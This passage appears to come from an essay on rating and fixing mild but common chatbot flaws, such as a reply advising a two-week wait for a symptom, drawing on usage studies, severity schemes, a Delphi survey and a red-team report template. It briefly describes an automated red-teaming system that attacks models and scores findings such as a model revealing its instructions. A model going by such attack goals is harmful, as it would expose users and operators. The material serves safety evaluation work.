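In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different forms of ChatGPT and different topics for four weeks, with no group that went without a chatbot. Participants who chose to spend more time with it were lonelier at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for how lonely they had been at the start. The extra time may have made them lonelier, or they may have spent more time with it because they were growing lonelier. The first version of the study also reported differences between voice and text, but according to Li and colleagues, the updated version found no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

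Another three-week trial randomly assigned people to talk to a companion chatbot or play word games. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports no significant effect on loneliness or social health, though the chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with other people after one and two weeks. Three weeks is too short to rule out harm that takes months to develop.

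Detecting small effects also requires large studies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size that Ibrahim and colleagues found, researchers need roughly 390 people in each group. For a difference of 0.02, they need about 39,000 in each. Few universities could follow that many people for a year, but large AI companies could. They already give updates to small groups of users before a general release. They could keep some randomly chosen users on the old version for several months, with their consent, and ask users of both versions about their health, their relationships and where they seek advice.

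A trial that gives a new version of a chatbot to randomly chosen individuals can miss harm that spreads from person to person, because people with the new version may pass its errors on to those without it. Researchers could instead give the new version to randomly chosen towns and compare how soon patients in each town see a doctor, including patients who never use the chatbot. They would need many towns, since a local outbreak or a new clinic could easily distort a comparison between two.

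Audits that involve users could find problems researchers would not think to measure. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, argues that one-off tests with imaginary users miss harms that emerge as a system adapts to a real person. Two people from the same demographic group may react differently to the same reply, and someone who once liked a personalised suggestion may later find it demeaning. Cha therefore wants users to be able to report harm as it arises. The alternative is to personalise the system further, so that it learns from repeated conversations what each user finds harmful. Cha warns that this could unfairly burden people from minorities with work and lost privacy.

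Cha focuses on harms that people can recognise and report. Someone who has adopted a false belief may be happy with the conversation that led to it, and a patient who waited two weeks to see a doctor may never learn that an earlier visit would have helped. Finding such cases would require medical records as well as users' reports. Li and colleagues warn that following people over time can threaten their privacy, and recommend getting consent, limiting storage and collecting only the data the study needs.

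## Severity ratings and what to do about a mild, common flaw

Studies that follow users for months could show whether a flaw does lasting damage, but a red team usually has to rate a finding within days. The result depends heavily on whether the rating scheme considers how many people are affected.

NIST, the US standards agency, defines risk in its AI Risk Management Framework (2023) as a combination of how likely an event is and how large its consequences would be. For a flaw that recurs, both have to describe the same event. In the worked estimate, each conversation about the symptom has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a serious outcome, but ten such outcomes are expected in a year, and the chance of at least one is above 99.99%. A reviewer who combines "almost certain" with the harm to one patient leaves out nine of those ten outcomes, and one who combines "one in a million" with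 the same harm leaves out nearly all of them.

### How three schemes count people

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an automated system that attacks a model to achieve a goal the tester chooses. The system rates each finding by the type of goal and by a score from 0 to 1 for how fully the model complied, without considering how many people are affected. A score of 0.9 or above is rated Critical for nine of the 15 types of goal and High for the other six, and lower scores get lower ratings.

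None of the 15 types covers mistaken advice, and a patient asking about a symptom has no harmful goal for the model to comply with. A tester could still file the fortnight reply under "harmful content", with the goal of making the model recommend too long a wait. The reply would then meet the goal completely and rate as Critical, even if the model gave it once in a million conversations. If the scorer gave the reply 0.4 because it also told the patient to come sooner if the symptom got worse, it would rate as Low. Ignoring frequency makes some sense for attacks, where a single success can be enough, but it makes the scheme a poor guide to ordinary advice.

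*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) scores the number of people affected separately from severity. Raters read short stories about harm from AI-generated news and gave each a severity from 1 to 5 and a magnitude from 1 ("A small number of people") to 5 ("The majority of people in society"). They also rated plausibility, which the researchers used only to exclude far-fetched stories. To compare policies, the researchers had an AI model rate the stories before and after each policy, then weighted the drop in severity at 0.65 and the drop in magnitude at 0.35.

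Raters can use the same weights to rank flaws. The fortnight reply reaches 200,000 people a year in the worked estimate, a small share of any large society, so its magnitude is 1. With a severity of 2, for a typical user who loses some sleep, it scores 0.65 × 2 + 0.35 × 1 = 1.65. With a severity of 5, for a patient who dies, it scores 3.6. A needless paragraph that wastes a minute for most of the population has a severity of 1 and a magnitude of 5, so it scores 2.4. The fortnight reply therefore ranks below the needless paragraph if the rater scores severity for the typical user, and above it if the rater scores severity for the patient who dies.

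Raters also disagreed widely about the stories. Six or seven people rated each one, and their reliability averaged only 0.07, where 1 would mean full agreement, so a single reviewer's severity score for the fortnight reply deserves little trust.

A severity level can also be defined partly by the number of people harmed. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts anonymously judged 24 AI risks over three rounds and saw one another's answers between rounds. On their scale, physical harm is "substantial" if it causes 1 to 99 casualties, "severe" up to a million deaths and "catastrophic" beyond that. Each expert spread 100 percentage points across all five levels instead of choosing one.

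If all ten serious outcomes in the worked estimate are deaths, the fortnight reply rates as "substantial". Given the uncertainty calculated earlier, a factor of nine in either direction, about 96 of the 100 points go to that level and two each to the levels above and below. Over the study's five-year horizon, the central estimate rises to 50 deaths and the chance of a "severe" total rises to about 27%. But if the ten patients are disabled rather than killed, the reply may rate only as "minor", the level for any number of injuries without loss of life.

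| Flaw | Rating by goal and score | Severity and magnitude, weighted | Delphi scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortnight reply | No suitable category | 1.65 or 3.6 | Substantial |
| A minute lost by most of the population | No suitable category | 2.4 | Negligible |
| Model reveals its standing instructions, harming nobody | Critical | 1.0 | Negligible |

A company using the first scheme would fix the leaked instructions first, but on the Delphi scale it would start with the fortnight reply.

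### The same advice for different people

Even a rating for one person depends on who that person is. *Safe for Whom?* tested this with 48 questions about health and money that anyone might ask. Professionals in each field invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client might be chronically ill, in debt and isolated.

GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without any information about the user. OpenAI's o3 model then rated the answers on a scale from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first for a generic user and then for a client whose profile it was given. The answers scored about 5 ("safe") for the generic user, 5 to 6 for low-vulnerability clients, and only 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for high-vulnerability clients. For medium-vulnerability clients, health answers lost about a point and financial answers hardly changed.

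Real users often say something about themselves, so a second experiment added up to five facts about the client to each question. Scores for the most vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, but a gap of about a point remained between ratings made with and without the profile. Choosing the facts that professionals considered most relevant, rather than those that users said they would be most likely to mention, made little difference. For health questions, the two lists of five shared an average of 4.5 facts.

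The study's weakness is that one AI model, o3, did all the rating, and nobody checked its scores against those of human experts. *Safe for Whom?* treats the similar results across three models and two subjects as some evidence that the ratings are reliable. But if o3 tends to mark down any advice given to someone described as vulnerable, that tendency would appear in all six combinations. The direction of the effect is plausible, since a two-week delay is riskier for a patient with a weakened immune system, but its size is much less certain.

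Averaging the ratings would hide the problem. If 60% of users were in a group scoring 5, 30% in a group scoring 4 and 10% in a group scoring 3, the average would be 4.5. A reviewer should rate each group separately and state its size, if known.

### Does everything look grave at a million users?

A developer could object that multiplying by millions of users makes every flaw look serious, so the argument from scale cannot help anyone decide what to fix. The Delphi study shows how this can happen. In pilot tests, the researchers had to raise the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion because some harms already cost more than $10 billion a year. Assuming no new safeguards, the experts then gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years. The five highest average severities were all between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. The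 experts may be right, but scores that close together don't help much in choosing which of those five risks to address first.

The best reply is to compare flaws with one another, using harm instead of the number of flawed replies. These figures are invented:

| Flaw | Conversations a year | Flawed replies | Serious outcomes | Serious outcomes per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date for a museum | 100 million | 5 million | 0 | 0 |
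| Fortnight reply | 10 million | 200,000 | 10 | 1 |
| Wrong dose of a rarely used drug | 50,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 400 |

The museum date error ranks first by number of flawed replies but last by number of serious outcomes. Doubling the number of users would double every total and leave the order unchanged. A large user base therefore doesn't make every flaw look serious, provided the estimate includes how often people act on a flawed reply and how much harm results each time.

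Comparing the total with the baseline also helps put it in perspective. The ten outcomes already exclude patients who would have waited anyway. Suppose 0.1% of people with the symptom have a serious outcome even after sound advice, and each conversation comes from a different person. Then there would be 10,000 serious outcomes a year without the flaw and 10,010 with it. This increase sounds trivial when described as one in a thousand but grave when described as ten extra serious outcomes, so a report that gives only one of these figures will mislead readers.

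The rate is the fairer figure for comparing companies. If two companies run the same model and one has ten times as many users, it will cause ten times the harm, but each user faces the same risk. The total is more useful for deciding where to send engineers and doctors. The reviewer has to say what the rate is a share of, because a company that wants to look safe will prefer whichever share is smallest. The same ten serious outcomes can be reported as one in a million conversations about the symptom, one in 20,000 flawed replies or one in 1,000 delayed visits.

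This answers most of the objection, but not all of it. Estimates as uncertain as the worked one often can't rank flaws reliably. If the central estimate is 10 serious outcomes for one flaw and 20 for another, and each estimate could independently be off by a factor of nine, there is about a one-in-three chance that the first flaw is worse. A ranking also doesn't show where to stop fixing flaws. The museum date may be worth correcting if it takes an engineer an hour, while a more harmful flaw may have to wait if the only available fix would do more damage than the flaw.

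### Choosing a remedy

The crudest fix for the fortnight reply is to tell everyone with the symptom to see a doctor immediately. This would reduce under-triage but increase over-triage, which already occurred in 65% of ChatGPT Health's responses to cases that patients could safely monitor at home.

Suppose the new advice prevents all ten serious outcomes, but also leads 5% of the ten million people who ask, or 500,000 people, to make a visit they would not otherwise have made. Each extra visit takes time a doctor could have spent on someone else. If each one raises another patient's risk of a serious outcome by more than one in 50,000, the new advice causes more serious outcomes than it prevents. At one in 10,000, the figure used earlier for the benefit of a freed appointment, the extra visits would cause 50 serious outcomes, compared with the ten prevented.

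Some extra visits would also catch a serious illness early. If one visit in 50,000 prevented a serious outcome this way, the fix would prevent 20 serious outcomes in total, and the break-even risk would rise to one in 25,000. Whether the fix does more good than harm therefore depends on how busy the clinics are and how many visitors are ill, which no test of the model can measure.

At $100 each, the extra visits also cost $50 million, or $5 million for each serious outcome prevented. On the Delphi scale, a loss of $1 million to $100 million is "substantial", the same level as ten deaths, so the flaw and its fix would get the same rating. Saeri and colleagues warn that different kinds of harm at the same level may not be equivalent.

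A narrower fix would correct the date only in the 2% of replies where it is too late. This could also prevent all ten outcomes without adding visits, because the 10,000 affected patients would have gone to the doctor anyway. But engineers would have to change the model's behaviour in those replies without changing it in the rest, which is technically difficult.

The model could also ask about warning signs before it gives advice. Suppose 1% of the ten million people who ask are seriously ill, and the question identifies 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. The model would then send 585,000 people to a doctor immediately instead of all ten million, though only about 15% of those sent would be seriously ill. It would miss 10,000 seriously ill people, so the date it gives everyone else still has to be safe. Some users will also close the app before they answer.

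To tell these fixes apart, a team has to test them on patients who can safely wait as well as those who can't. A test with only urgent cases would give a perfect score to a model that sent everybody to hospital.

Barnett and colleagues show how much the choice of remedies depends on whether cost and public support are considered alongside harm reduction. They searched for the best policy combinations against harms such as political manipulation, using AI-written stories and AI ratings of how much each combination reduced the harm. When only harm reduction counted, the best combinations contained 11 measures on average, some of which experts considered unworkable. When cost and public support were weighted equally with harm reduction, one or two measures were enough, and severity still fell by an average of 1.28 points, compared with 1.76 for the larger combinations. These scores measure how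 bad a story seems, so they do not show that the policies would work, but they suggest that searching for the greatest reduction in harm can select many measures that add little.

### Choosing a reply for everyone who might send the message

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, offers them a way to think about this trade-off. Because Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to, the document suggests imagining all the people who might plausibly send a given message and asking which way of responding would be best overall. The reply then works as a policy, because it applies to everyone in that group.

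The constitution introduces the idea mainly for requests that somebody could misuse. Some are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would do harm, while others are fine to answer even if most senders mean harm, because they could do little. The same reasoning applies to innocent questions from people who differ in how ill they are.

Let *p* be the share of senders who are seriously ill, *B* the benefit to an ill person of going to a doctor immediately, and *C* the cost of an unnecessary urgent visit. If everyone follows the advice, sending them all immediately is better than telling them all to wait when

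*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*

If 1% of senders are seriously ill, *B* has to be more than 99 times *C*. If the message mentions a warning sign and 20% of the people who send such a message are seriously ill, *B* only has to be more than four times *C*. So the right policy depends on the exact message, and a follow-up question helps because it splits senders into two groups that need different advice.

Applying the rule requires an estimate of *p*, which neither the model nor a tester can get from a single message. The rule also adds up gains and losses across people, which some of the philosophers discussed earlier would reject when the losses are trivial and the gain is a life. The best reply for the whole group may still be unsafe for its most vulnerable members. The constitution is also not proof that Claude follows this advice, so testers still have to measure what Claude tells patients.

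### What to put in the report

The automated system that Dheekonda and colleagues built keeps good evidence of what happened. Each finding contains the prompt, the model's response, the method of attack, a score, a severity rating and a link to the full conversation. For a mild flaw, the developer also needs to know how often it occurs and how it could hurt someone. A report on the fortnight reply might look like this, with invented results:

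| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The model sometimes recommends waiting two weeks. Five doctors independently said that these patients need an appointment within one week. |
| Variants tried | 1,000 wordings, each sent once in a new session of the consumer app, with the model version and dates |
| Failure rate | 20 of 1,000, or 2% (95% interval 1.2% to 3.1%). Fifteen of the 20 failures followed messages of fewer than ten words. |
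| Who is exposed | People who describe this symptom and ask what to do. The testers do not know how many there are. |
| Route to harm | The user believes the reply and puts off a visit, and a serious illness gets worse in the meantime. |
| Unknowns | How many users would have waited anyway, how many change their plans, and whether seriously ill people are easier or harder to reassure |
| Who should measure next | The company's data team can count the conversations. Researchers can randomly assign volunteers to read the flawed reply or a sound one and compare their decisions. Doctors can estimate the risk of a two-week wait. |

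To calculate the failure rate, the testers also need to record the replies without the flaw, which Microsoft's suggested template for findings leaves out. They should report separate rates for short and long messages so that the data team can weight each rate by how often patients send that kind of message.

Testers should leave unknown figures blank rather than guess, because once someone multiplies a guessed uptake of 5% by the other figures, readers can mistake it for a measurement. If the form requires a single severity rating, testers can note whether it applies to a typical user, the worst-affected user or all users together. They should also send the report to someone who can search the company's logs and fill in the exposure.
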